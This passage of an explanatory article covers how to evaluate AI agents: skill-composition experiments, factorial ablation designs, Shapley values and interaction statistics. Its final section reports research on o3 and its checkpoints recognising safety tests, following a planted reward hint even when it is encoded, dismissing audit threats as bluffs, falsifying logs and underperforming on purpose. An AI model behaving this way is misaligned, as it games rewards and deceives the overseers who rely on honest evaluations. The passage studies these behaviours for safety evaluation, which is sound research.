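| Digits, Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100% | 27 of 27 |
| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Records, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% | 30 of 30 |

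A digit pair counted as interfering if its accuracy was significantly below the product in at least two of three training runs. For records, one call had to be significantly worse than two, by at least 10 points. The 88.2% is low mainly because the model failed to learn one skill in one run. Without that run, it would be 98.1%.

Weak skills can't explain these results, because 70 of the 72 trained digit skills would have passed an entry test that required 90% accuracy from each skill on its own. Correlated failures can't explain them either, since they could bring two such skills down to 80% at worst. In the two-call test, the second skill handled exactly the output that the first skill passes to it in a pair, which counts against unusual input as the cause. That output can differ from the ordinary strings in the second skill's own test. For example, one skill leaves only 0s, 1s and 2s.

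The two-call test changes several things at once. The model does more computation, receives the intermediate string as text, and never has both blocks in the same prompt. Having the model write out the shifted string before answering in a single call would help separate these changes, because both blocks would still be in the prompt, but the study didn't include written reasoning.

### Looking for the cause

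The models could do some pairs of operations in one call. When the researchers paired a new skill with an operation from training, median accuracy was 100% in either order for all four digit models.

However, a change in spacing alone could disable a skill. A language model tracks each token's position in the prompt. The researchers raised the position numbers after a skill's block by 20, as if 20 more tokens stood there, without inserting any. All 66 skills tested had worked at least 80% of the time alone. With the gap, 63 of them had an effect in fewer than 20% of answers, even though the model had no second skill to apply. In an ordinary prompt, the second skill's block fills those positions, so this test shows that the skills are fragile, but not how much of the original failure comes from position.

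The researchers then retrained the skills with random blocks or filler text in half of the prompts. In the smallest model, every skill then worked despite these insertions and scored 100% alone, but the median pair still scored 0.3%. To control for length and size, the researchers replaced the second skill with a random block of the same length and numerical size. On the two smaller Qwen models, the first skill worked with the random block but not with the real second skill in 25 and 23 of the 27 pairs. This happened in only 12 and 9 pairs on the other two models, mostly because the random block also disrupted the first skill. So on at least two models, something about the learned content of the second block causes harm that its length and size don't explain.

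Training the skills together helped a great deal, but only when each skill kept the partner it had trained with. On the two smaller Qwen models, median accuracy for these pairs rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. The researchers then replaced each partner with another block that had learned the same operation separately. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, but median accuracy for the new pairs fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. It was 0% for operations withheld from training altogether.

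This is the most damaging result for tests of separate parts. Two blocks can pass the same test of the same operation even though only one of them works with a given partner, because the test measures each block by itself and the difference appears only when they are combined with other blocks. The researchers devised the replacement test and the check with familiar operations after seeing earlier results, so both need repeating. All the models were small (0.5 to 7 billion parameters), and none had to decide which skills to apply or in what order.

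Most agents store their skills as text or code, so the researchers also wrote each record-editing skill as a document with a procedure and two worked examples. The documents raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy in one call from 2% to 70%. Using them over two calls gave 87%. When the two edits changed different fields of the record, one call came within 10 points of two calls on 16 of 18 pairs. When both edits changed the total and their order mattered, as with adding 5 and doubling, one call didn't come that close on any of the six pairs. Loading all six documents instead of the two needed cut accuracy on the different-field pairs from about 90% to between 41% and 62%. The documents contain more information than the soft prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that text itself combines better.

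Adjusting one skill in a failed pair with only eight combined examples improved many pairs, but that skill's median accuracy when tested alone dropped to between 1% and 23%. Practicing the original task as well kept that accuracy at 89% or more but took twice as many examples. In a larger repair on the smallest model, accuracy reached 90% on pairs used in training but rose only from 6% to 10% on pairs with an unfamiliar first skill.

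### Training models to combine what they know

Those experiments left the language model unchanged. Other researchers have trained the whole model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught 25 functions for altering text to Llama-3.1-8B. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", which deletes repeated neighboring letters, and "func_15", which puts brackets around every letter. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b», but the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b».

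Further reinforcement learning on single functions brought the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. By the product rule, it should then have solved 81% of problems with two functions and 73% of those with three. But it solved fewer than 25% of the problems with two functions and almost none of those with three.

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, by contrast, raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. The test used functions that this stage of training had left out. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs raised accuracy on three functions by less than one point. After reinforcement learning, the model less often ignored or misread how the functions fitted together, and 55% of its remaining failures were errors in predicting a single function. Some of the ability also carried over to Countdown, a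 puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training on pairs of text functions, a model that already had the basic Countdown skills solved 35% of three-level problems.

In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning on separate skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but usually failed problems that required two skills together, even after mastering both. The training included no such combined problems, so this result agrees with what Yuan and colleagues found after training on single functions.

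*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single-step problems with training on combined problems, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In a single-step problem, the model might have to insert a 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which makes [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined problem, it might then have to delete the first item and insert a 5 at position 1, which makes [2, 5, 4, 3]. Models trained on single steps got better at those but improved little on combined problems, while models trained on combined problems improved at both. In a pilot study with software tools, a model trained on requests that needed one tool call also did poorly on requests that needed several.

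Both groups had the same number of training steps, but the group trained on combined problems got more practice at each operation, because a combined problem contains several. That extra practice can't explain the clearest case, which is problems where separate branches of a calculation have to merge. Every model, including the untrained one, was nearly perfect at the single steps in these problems. On longer combined problems, the model trained on single steps fell to almost zero, while the model trained on combined problems did far better. Since these models had almost the same scores on the single steps, no formula that uses only those scores could have predicted both results.

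Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) argue in *Select and Improve* that such training brings out an ability that was already there rather than creating a new one. They taught copies of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or either way at random. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the forward-only copies leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only copies at about 50%. The copies taught both methods reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which method suited which puzzle, and no new method appeared. But in a workshop study, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a model learned to solve problems that it had rarely solved before training, even when given many more attempts.

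This disagreement is partly about terminology. Yuan and colleagues count the ability to nest two known functions as a new skill, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat better chaining of steps as an improvement to an existing strategy. Under either description, knowing the parts wasn't enough to do the whole task.

Training on combined problems also benefits somewhat larger models. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) joined existing problems with checkable answers into two-part problems, trained models on them, and tested the models on three-part problems.

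| Model size (parameters) | Trained on the original problems | Trained with two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

These models are still far smaller than the leading models of 2026, which may not have gaps of the same size. But the results suggest that the gap depends on training as well as scale.

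Even after training, success can depend on how the parts are arranged. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, using Countdown. To make 10 from 2, 3, 4 and 6, a model could write ((6 − 4) + 3) × 2 or 2 × (3 + (6 − 4)). The two expressions contain the same operations at the same depth, but models remained weaker at the second type, where the nested part is on the right, perhaps because the model has to write "2 ×" before it has worked out what to multiply. In general, though, the models could reuse what they had learned in arrangements they hadn't seen in training.

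### What a test of the parts has to include

He and colleagues give a formula for how far a test of single steps can be trusted:

P(whole fails) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on the test, and C measures how much more often a given situation comes up in a full task than in the test. If the test contains every situation in the same proportion as the full task, C equals the number of steps. With a 1% error rate and ten steps, the full task then fails at most 10% of the time.

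Suppose one type of situation makes up 1% of the test but comes up once in every full task. C is then at least 100, and the formula no longer guarantees anything. The model might make all its errors in that situation, like a model that always gets the same move of a puzzle wrong. If the situation is missing from the test, even a perfect score is no evidence that the model can handle it. This is why He and colleagues' single-step tests have a problem with merging branches, which give the model several possible next steps at once, as a single-step problem never does.

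It is safer to infer success on the parts from success on the whole. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the result, a model that completes 95% of full tasks must get the first step right at least 95% of the time. A lower score on a separate test of that step would suggest a fault in the test, as with some of STaD's scores for isolated skills.

So the inputs for each part should come from real runs of the whole task, in realistic proportions. But the formula also assumes that the model handles a given situation equally well in the test and in the full task. This is the pure insertion assumption again, and it failed for the soft prompts. Each part therefore also has to be tested in the full setup, with the other skills installed and the prompt laid out as it will be in use.

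Testing a part only in the full setup can be misleading. When the soft-prompt researchers installed all six digit skills in the smallest model, its accuracy at a single skill fell from 100% to 9%, because it produced the new skill tokens instead of digits. They blocked those tokens in their main experiments. Without the block, the product rule would have predicted about 1% accuracy for pairs, and pairs would have scored about 1%, so the comparison would not have revealed the interference.

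The test also has to cover the connections between parts. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* gives a proof that, under certain conditions, learned skills can be recombined in new tasks if the connections those tasks need occurred in training. Pairs of skills are therefore the natural thing to test. Six skills form 30 ordered pairs, and 50 skills form 2,450, which is still few enough for a program to test. The same 50 skills form 117,600 sequences of three different skills.

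Results for pairs can replace the product rule as a forecast for longer sequences. If each skill is affected only by the one just before it, then

P(A, B and C) ≈ P(A and B) × P(B and C) / P(B)

Suppose skills A, B and C each succeed 95% of the time, A and B together succeed 80% of the time, and B and C together succeed 90% of the time. The product rule predicts an 86% success rate for all three together, and the formula based on pairs predicts 76%. Testing a sample of real three-skill tasks would show whether 76% is about right. If only 50% succeeded, the skills would be interfering with each other in some way that tests of pairs don't detect.

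If a task requires the model to choose which skills to use, the test should too. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that recognizing the combination and matching each skill to the right step is crucial to learning a combined task from examples. A test that names the skills and their order doesn't check whether the model can do this.

Finally, the results apply only to the versions tested. If the warehouse company replaces its route planner, it has to test the new one together with counting, even if the new one also scores 85% alone.

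## Does the order in which components are added change the answer?

The order can change the answer by a lot. Suppose an agent completes 10% of a set of tasks unaided, 12% with a memory store, 12% with a planning routine and 70% with both (the numbers are invented). A researcher who adds memory first finds that memory adds 2 points and planning adds 58. One who adds planning first finds the reverse. Neither made a mistake, but the first will report that planning makes the agent work and the second that memory does.

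This happens when two aids are of little use without each other, perhaps because the agent soon forgets any plan it can't store. If the two aids do the same job instead, the credit goes the other way:

| | Neither | Memory only | Planning only | Both | Credit if added first | Credit if added second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 10% | 12% | 12% | 70% | 2 | 58 |
| Both do the same job | 10% | 60% | 60% | 62% | 50 | 2 |

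An interaction is a difference of differences. It is the gain from memory when planning is present, minus the gain from memory when planning is absent:

interaction = (both − planning only) − (memory only − neither)

The interaction is (70 − 12) − (12 − 10) = 56 points in the first case and (62 − 60) − (60 − 10) = −48 points in the second. Swapping memory and planning in the formula gives the same answer. The interaction equals the change in a component's credit when it is added second instead of first, so the order of two components matters only if they interact.

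A series of stages can't reveal this, because it visits only three of the four combinations.

### Two tools that overlap

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of the second kind. The agent it studies, based on GPT-5.2, translates theorems from textbook English into Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. The researchers could give the agent up to three tools: a compiler that reports errors, a search tool that looks up names in Lean's library, and a small specialist model that drafts a translation. They tested all eight combinations on 400 theorems. They counted a translation as correct if it compiled and two language models agreed that it meant the same as the original.

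| Other tools | Without the compiler | With the compiler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Search | 33.00% | 62.00% |
| Drafting | 24.50% | 58.75% |
| Search and drafting | 36.00% | 60.50% |

Search adds 13.25 points if it is added first, but only 0.75 if the agent already has the compiler, an interaction of −12.5 points. The interaction is −9.75 points when the agent also has the drafting tool, and the average of the two is −11.1. Search probably adds little after the compiler because the agent can already learn from error messages that a name doesn't exist.

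The 19.75% comes from a model that answered once, while every agent with a tool worked in several steps, so the gain from the first tool added includes any effect of the extra steps. Those steps can't explain the overlap between search and the compiler. Among agents that already had the drafting tool, and so already worked in several steps, search added 11.5 points without the compiler and 1.75 with it.

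Search may still save money even if it gets no credit for raising the success rate. On the 384 theorems with complete records, it cut the number of compiler runs from 1,496 to 1,050.

### Testing every combination

Zhang and colleagues used a full factorial design, which tests every combination of components. With k components that are either present or absent, there are 2ᵏ combinations, so five components give 32 and ten give 1,024. Adding five components one at a time in a single order takes only 6 stages, but the 32 combinations include the stages of all 120 possible orders.

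A full factorial design, which tests every combination of components, doesn't have to use more runs than a series that adds them one at a time. Suppose a company has a budget of 960 runs and success rates are near 50%. A series of six stages gets 160 runs per stage, so the estimated effect of each step has a standard error of 5.6 points. The full factorial design gets only 30 runs per combination, but the company can estimate a component's average effect by comparing all 480 runs that include it with the 480 that don't, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points. The standard error for an interaction between two components is 6.5 points, only slightly larger than for a single step in the series. The main extra work is building 32 working versions of the agent.

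*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common aids: planning, tools, memory, a format for structured reasoning, and reflection on each step. Each aid was a block of instructions in the prompt. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by current standards. The main test was 100 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, scored from 0 to 1 by how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

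Tools alone did best, at 0.284. Here is what a researcher would have seen by adding the aids in the order in which Liu lists them:

| Stage | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No aids | 0.047 | |
| Planning | 0.010 | −0.037 |
| Planning and tools | 0.204 | +0.194 |
| ... and memory | 0.178 | −0.026 |
| ... and reasoning | 0.210 | +0.032 |
| ... and reflection | 0.210 | 0 |

This series would suggest keeping at least four of the aids. It never includes tools alone because it adds planning first. When Liu repeated some of the combinations with ten random seeds, tools alone still beat all five aids together, 0.233 to 0.177.

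Liu also found that a model that adds up a fixed effect for each aid accounts for 92% of the variation among the 32 scores. It predicted left-out combinations better than a model with interactions between pairs of aids, and Liu concludes that the effects are mostly additive. The 92% is weak support for that, because the presence or absence of tools alone accounts for about 86% of the variation, calculated from the same scores. The tools block also contained the instructions for submitting an answer, so agents without it were bound to score badly. An additive model can fit the difference between scores with and without tools and still miss how the other four aids affect each other.

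The order in which components are added is easy to confuse with the order in which they appear in the prompt. In a preliminary test, Liu rearranged the components within the prompt, and for the agent with planning and tools, the best arrangement scored 62% higher than the worst. If a researcher always puts the newest component at the end of the prompt, series that add the same components in different orders will end with different layouts, and their final scores may differ as a result. Giving each component a fixed place in the prompt avoids this.

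### Testing only some of the combinations

A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen part of the 2ᵏ cells. The saving has a price, which the invented agent can illustrate. Suppose it can also have a self-checking routine that does nothing at all. There are now eight cells, and a researcher tests four of them:

| Cell | Success |
|---|---|
| Memory only | 12% |
| Planning only | 12% |
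| Self-check only | 10% |
| All three | 70% |

Each component is present in two cells and absent from two, so the researcher subtracts the average score without it from the average score with it. Memory comes out at (12 + 70)/2 − (12 + 10)/2 = 30 points, and so does planning. The self-check comes out at (10 + 70)/2 − (12 + 12)/2 = 28 points, although it has no effect, because the only cell that combines memory and planning also contains the self-check. These four scores can't show whether the gain comes from the self-check or from memory and planning working together. Statisticians call such effects aliased, and *Fractional Factorial Experiments*, a textbook chapter, describes the aim of a good fraction as keeping the important effects from being aliased with one another.

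Running a larger fraction of the possible combinations works better. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four aids for an agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator: a search tool, a page of notes, a validator the agent could call while working, and a final check that stopped it from handing in invalid files. They ran 8 of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that no interaction between two aids could be mistaken for the effect of a single aid. On a scale from 0 to 1, the search tool lowered the average score by 0.037, and the other aids each changed it by no more than 0.011.

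Interactions between pairs are still aliased with each other in this design. Each of the eight cells has an even number of aids, so whenever search and the final check are both on or both off, the validator and the notes are also both on or both off. Ho and colleagues justify the factorial approach by imagining that search and the final check help only in combination. Their eight cells could show that a pair interacts, but not whether it is search and the final check or the validator and the notes.

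Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, plan an experiment that would separate the pairs. It tests 16 of the 32 combinations of five additions to a coding agent, such as a to-do list and a planning mode. They can then estimate each addition's average effect and all ten pairwise interactions, assuming that interactions among three or more additions are negligible. That assumption may well be true, but the largest apparent interaction in Liu's data involves three aids (tools, reasoning and reflection). That result comes from a single seed and has a very wide margin of error.

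A simpler check is to add each component by itself to the bare agent, remove each by itself from the full agent, and compare the results. For five components this takes 12 cells, including the bare and full agents. In the first invented case, adding memory to the bare agent raises the score by 2 points, but removing it from the full agent lowers the score by 58, so the two components must interact. Ho and colleagues warn that neither adding nor removing components one at a time is enough to separate interactions from individual effects. Doing both will usually reveal that some components interact, but with five components it won't show which ones.

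How much testing is needed depends on the purpose. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a sequence of one-factor comparisons is usually enough to find the first claim of credit that the evidence doesn't support. That seems right for checking claims. Dividing credit among the components takes more testing because, as the same source notes, the result of removing a component holds only for the configuration in which it was removed.

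### Averaging over all the orders

If the credit depends on the order, one obvious solution is to try every order and take the average. This average is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to share the winnings of a group among its members. The results for the Lean agent are complete enough to calculate it:

| Order of adding | Compiler | Search | Drafting |
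|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler, search, drafting | 41.50 | 0.75 | −1.50 |
| Compiler, drafting, search | 41.50 | 1.75 | −2.50 |
| Search, compiler, drafting | 29.00 | 13.25 | −1.50 |
| Search, drafting, compiler | 24.50 | 13.25 | 3.00 |
| Drafting, compiler, search | 34.25 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| Drafting, search, compiler | 24.50 | 11.50 | 4.75 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **32.5** | **7.0** | **1.2** |

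The three averages add up to the total gain of 40.75 points, as do the figures in each row. The compiler contributes the most by a wide margin in every order. The gain from search varies from less than 1 point to more than 13, and its average of 7 is a poor estimate for any of the six orders.

In the first invented case, memory adds 2 points in one order and 58 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 30. Planning's is also 30. A different agent scores 10%, 40%, 40% and 70% in the four cells. Each aid adds 30 points in either order, so the Shapley values are again 30 and 30. Although the Shapley values are the same for both agents, a company that could afford only one aid would gain 30 points with the second agent and only 2 with the first. In the case where the two aids do the same job, each has a Shapley value of 26, but the company could drop either one and lose only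 2 points.

A component whose average contribution is near zero can still lower the score when it is added to certain other components. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) reports that reflection contributed little to its agents. Reflection also has a Shapley value of almost zero (+0.004) in Liu's experiment, where tools have +0.177 and planning −0.029. Over ten seeds, however, adding reflection to tools alone lowered the score by 0.040, while adding it to tools and reasoning raised it by only 0.005.

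Calculating exact Shapley values requires all 2ᵏ cells, so it doesn't save any tests. It also requires a decision about what "without" a component means. *Agents that Matter* (2026) calculated Shapley values for the members of teams of AI agents. In two kinds of team, removing the agent that wrote the code had a value of −0.62 or −0.64, by far the largest effect among the workers on that task. Improving the same agent's prompt gained only 0.02 to 0.03. Removal shows how much the team depends on a member, while a better prompt shows how much that member can improve, so the two can rank members differently.

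### How many runs an interaction takes

Interactions are harder to detect than steps because they combine four noisy scores instead of two. If each score comes from n runs and a single run has variance v, then

variance of a step = v/n + v/n = 2v/n

variance of an interaction = v/n + v/n + v/n + v/n = 4v/n

Measuring an interaction as precisely as a step takes four times as many runs, because there are twice as many cells and each needs twice as many runs. Telling a stage with 80% success from one with 70% takes about 290 runs per stage, or 580 in total. Detecting an interaction of 10 points takes about 2,300 runs in total if all four cells are about equally noisy.

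Most interactions are probably smaller than the steps they modify, so measuring them takes even more runs. In an example from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, an experiment with 100 people finds an effect, and a follow-up needs 800 people to show that some condition reduces that effect by 70%. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, bases its figure on an interaction half as large as the main effect. Estimating it takes four times as many runs because of the extra noise, and four times as many again because the effect is half the size.

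Liu's results show that small samples can mislead. With tools present and one seed, the interaction between reasoning and reflection is (0.271 − 0.212) − (0.217 − 0.284) = 0.126, which would be a large effect on this test. Averaged over ten seeds, the interaction is (0.220 − 0.193) − (0.215 − 0.233) = 0.045, about a third as large. If those averages are independent, the standard error is about 0.022, so the interaction is barely distinguishable from zero even with ten seeds.

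With the single seed, adding reasoning to tools lowered the score, but adding it to planning, tools and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. That increase looks doubtful because the agent that scored 0.254 averaged only 0.170 over ten seeds.

Researchers often make such errors worse by checking whether each gain is significant instead of testing the difference between them. Suppose memory adds 12 points without planning and 8 points with it, each with a standard error of 5. Only the first gain is statistically significant, so a researcher might conclude that memory works only without planning. But the gains differ by 4 points, with a standard error of about 7, so the difference isn't significant. Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons so many studies seem to have found interactions.

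### Points, ratios and odds

Suppose the agent scores 20% with neither a memory aid nor a planning aid, 40% with either one alone, and 80% with both. The memory aid adds 20 points without the planning aid and 40 points with it, an interaction of 20 points. But the memory aid doubles the score in both cases, so there is no interaction if the researcher compares ratios.

Both descriptions are correct, and the better choice depends on how the components work. Suppose each task has two parts. Memory raises success on the first part from 40% to 80%, planning raises success on the second from 50% to 100%, and neither aid affects the other part. Under the product rule, the score is 20% with neither aid, 40% with either one alone, and 80% with both. Pure insertion holds, since each part works the same whatever else is present, but the first aid added still gets credit for 20 points and the second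 for 40. Each aid doubles the score in either order, so ratios are the natural comparison when a task needs all its parts.

If each aid instead gives the agent another independent way to succeed, each should remove a fixed fraction of the remaining failures. One aid cuts failures from 80% to 60%, a reduction of a quarter, so two should cut them to 45% and raise success to 55%. A success rate of 80% would then be much better than expected.

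The first two invented cases depend less on this choice. Where each aid needs the other, multiplying the ratios predicts about 14% for both together, but the actual figure is 70%. Where the aids do the same job, assuming independent chances of success predicts 82%, but the actual figure is 62%.

Scores near 100% cause particular trouble because they leave little room to improve. Suppose an aid raises one agent from 50% to 70% and a stronger agent from 90% to 97%. The stronger agent gains fewer percentage points (7 versus 20), but its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a larger factor (3.6 versus 2.3). Logistic regression, a standard method for analyzing successes and failures, works with odds. A 2017 Data Colada post warns that the sign of an interaction in such a regression may not match the sign of its effect on the outcome.

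However, some interactions appear on every scale. If an aid helps in one setting and hurts in another, its effects differ whether they are measured in points, ratios or odds. In Liu's experiment, adding reflection to tools lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score but raised the 70-billion-parameter version's score from 0.369 to 0.441, though the second result comes from one seed. Baltes and Treude describe a comparison of three models with three harnesses, in which changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine cases.

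### The five stages of AREX-2

*AREX-2* (2026) is a good example of what a real series can and can't show. The paper's agent, also called AREX-2, was made by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which trained an existing model, Qwen3.8-27B, on records of other agents improving their work over many rounds. In each round, the agent submits a solution, gets feedback and tries to do better. The series uses MLE-bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions. An agent's score is how often it wins a medal, as a percentage of the competitions, and each figure is the mean of three seeds. "Skills" are short documents of advice in the agent's prompt.

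| Stage | Model | Skills | Rounds | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Base | None | Base number | 28.8 | |
| M1 | Base | General | Base number | 41.2 | +12.4 |
| M2 | Base | General and task-specific | More | 68.2 | +27.0 |
| M3 | Trained | General and task-specific | Base number | 75.8 | +7.6 |
| M4 | Trained | General and task-specific | More | 81.8 | +6.0 |

The largest step, from M1 to M2, adds both task-specific skills and extra rounds, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 27 points is due to each. The next step also changes two things, replacing the model and removing the extra rounds. Such comparisons are common. Baltes and Treude examined 782 comparisons in published experiments with coding agents, mostly using language models to do the reading, and found that 298 changed more than one thing.

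Comparing M2 with M4, which aren't next to each other in the series, isolates the effect of training. Both stages have the same skills and rounds, so only the model changes, and the trained model scores 13.6 points higher. This is the only clean comparison of the two models, and it applies to agents that have all the skills and many rounds. No stage tests the trained model without skills.

The academy's main claim is that training teaches a model to make good use of extra rounds. The trained model gains 6.0 points from them, but to know whether training made the difference, we also need to know how much the base model gains. That requires the score of the base model with all the skills and the base number of rounds, which the series doesn't include. We'll call this score x.

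| | Base number of rounds | More rounds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, all skills | x | 68.2 | 68.2 − x |
| Trained model, all skills | 75.8 | 81.8 | 6.0 |

The interaction between training and extra rounds is 6.0 − (68.2 − x), or x − 62.2. If x were 50, the base model would gain 18.2 points from the extra rounds, about three times the trained model's 6.0. If x were 65, it would gain 3.2. Measured in points, the claim holds only if x is above 62.2, so task-specific skills alone would have to account for at least 21 of the 27 points between M1 and M2. Measured in odds, the threshold is slightly lower, at about 60, because the trained model has less room to improve. If x is between the two thresholds, the answer depends on the scale.

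The missing cell would also show how much training adds when there are few rounds. If extra rounds don't hurt the base model, x is at most 68.2, so training adds at least 7.6 points there.

Running that cell once might not give a clear answer. MLE-bench Lite has 22 competitions, so three seeds give 66 attempts per stage, and the 6.0-point difference between M3 and M4 is four medals. The standard error of that difference could be as large as 7 points, and the interaction's could be as large as 11. If x were 50, the interaction would be −12 points, only a little larger in size than its possible standard error, so the academy would need more seeds in all four cells to be sure that extra rounds help the base model more.

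## Can a staged series separate what a model can do from what it tends to do?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave the model a task and scored how well it did. Safety researchers often want to measure how frequently a model misbehaves without being asked to. They can also do this by adding components one at a time, but a change in the misbehavior rate between two stages has more possible causes. The new component may have changed what the model can do, which goal it pursues, or whether it treats the scenario as a test.

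Test recognition is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warehouse agent makes up its count in 20% of runs when it takes the warehouse for real, but never when it suspects a test. Then

rate of made-up counts = 20% × share of runs in which the agent suspects nothing

If the agent suspects a test in 10% of runs, the company sees a dishonesty rate of 18%. The company then adds a message threatening to replace the agent, and the rate falls to 10%. The threat may have made the agent more honest, or the message may have been so theatrical that the agent now suspects a test in half of its runs, which would also give 10%.

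### A scenario with nothing to see through

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked this kind of suspicion in the reasoning model o3 during reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. The share of safety-test runs in which the model said it was in a safety test rose from 2% to 20.6%, but it stayed at zero on capability tests. On both kinds of test, the model also reasoned more about how somebody might be grading or monitoring it, which the researchers call metagaming.

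In the original scenario, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. One control reversed this incentive, so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the original scenario, where the model had a possible motive to underperform.

In the transcripts, the model didn't seem to be mainly trying to work out whether a scenario was real. It often recognized a safety test, reasoned at length and misbehaved anyway. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a minimal scenario that removes the question, because it has no story that could be real or fake. The model has to answer with a number, and the prompt contains both a direct instruction and a stray-looking field hinting that a different answer, an odd number, would earn a reward. The researchers' "gaming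 rate" is the share of answers that follow the hint.

Any of these models can easily produce an odd or an even number on request, so a difference in the gaming rate should mainly reflect a difference in tendency rather than ability. The researchers then changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Rival explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the reward field | The hint is so conspicuous that the model acts on it whatever it means | The model followed hints about a "score" or "grade" more as training went on, but not hints about a "cost", "loss" or "evaluation" |
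| Reword the instruction | The result depends on one phrasing | The rate changed a lot, but stayed highest late in training |
| Encode the hint | The model reacts only to what is easy to read | Late in training, it decoded the hint and followed it |
| Say that following the hint is misaligned or unwanted | The model has misunderstood the request | Late in training, it still followed the hint in some runs |
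| Announce audits or human review | The model expects nobody to notice | Audits had some effect, but neither notice stopped the behavior |

The renaming test shows that the model responds to what the field means. It is weaker evidence of how the model weighs the field against the instruction. If odd numbers are penalized, the hint and the instruction both discourage them, so a model that follows either one gives the same answer.

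The encoded hint is a program in Brainfuck, a programming language notorious for being hard to read. It prints "reward = value % 2", which is 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one. Decoding the program without running it takes the model a lot of effort, which makes a careless reaction to a prominent word unlikely. But an early version of the model might ignore the hint because it can't read it, so a rising gaming rate in this variation could reflect better decoding. Asking each version simply to decode the program would separate that ability from the tendency to game. The model may also take the encoded message as an invitation to solve a puzzle.

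Telling the model that following the hint would be misaligned is the most direct way to test whether it is confused. The late version followed the hint in some runs even after increasingly emphatic instructions not to. This is evidence against a simple misunderstanding, but its strength depends on how often the model gives an odd number by mistake when there is no hint.

In the audit variation, the prompt gave the percentage of responses that somebody would check for compliance. The model still followed the hint in some runs even when a check was almost certain. Another version stated that a human would read the reasoning behind any response that broke the instructions. In several of these cases, the model reasoned that the threat was a bluff. The researchers therefore warn against assuming that a model believes the consequences a prompt describes.

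### Three versions of o3

The researchers compared o3 as OpenAI released it with two checkpoints (saved copies of the model), one from early in capability training and one from late in it. The late checkpoint had the highest gaming rate under every wording of the instruction they tried. Both checkpoints predate safety training, so that training can't explain why the rate rose between them. The released model had been through safety training, which may have removed the tendency to game or only hidden it.

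Schoen and Nitishinskaya report how three other scenarios changed between the late checkpoint and the released model.

| Scenario | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Released o3 | Misconduct, late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | | |

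The first row looks like a success, but a model that had learned not to write such thoughts down could produce the same numbers. In the second row, both measures got worse. Someone who tested only one of these scenarios could reach very different conclusions about what the safety training did, depending on which one they chose.

### Why did the model follow the hint?

In the comments under the post, one of the researchers rejects the common view that the late checkpoint was motivated only by reward on the current task, and says that "we can't tell what it is". A model might seek reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as getting through training with its other goals intact. Both kinds of model would reason about reward, so their reasoning doesn't show which kind they are.

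One commenter disagreed, arguing that a model with long-term plans would avoid such an obvious trick because the trick reveals its misalignment and developers can train it away. On this view, the toy scenario works as a kind of honesty test, and the result showed that the late checkpoint was a simple reward-seeker.

The researcher replied that the late checkpoint had never been trained to seem well behaved, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from following the hint. Even a model with long-term plans might correctly judge that no developer would do an expensive retraining over a toy problem. Still, the researcher thought this model was probably not pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it couldn't yet do long tasks.

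They also disagreed about the released o3. The commenter thought safety training had mostly stopped the behavior for the right reasons. The researcher was confident that o3 often held back because it recognized a test, but hadn't yet run the experiment to check this in the toy scenario.

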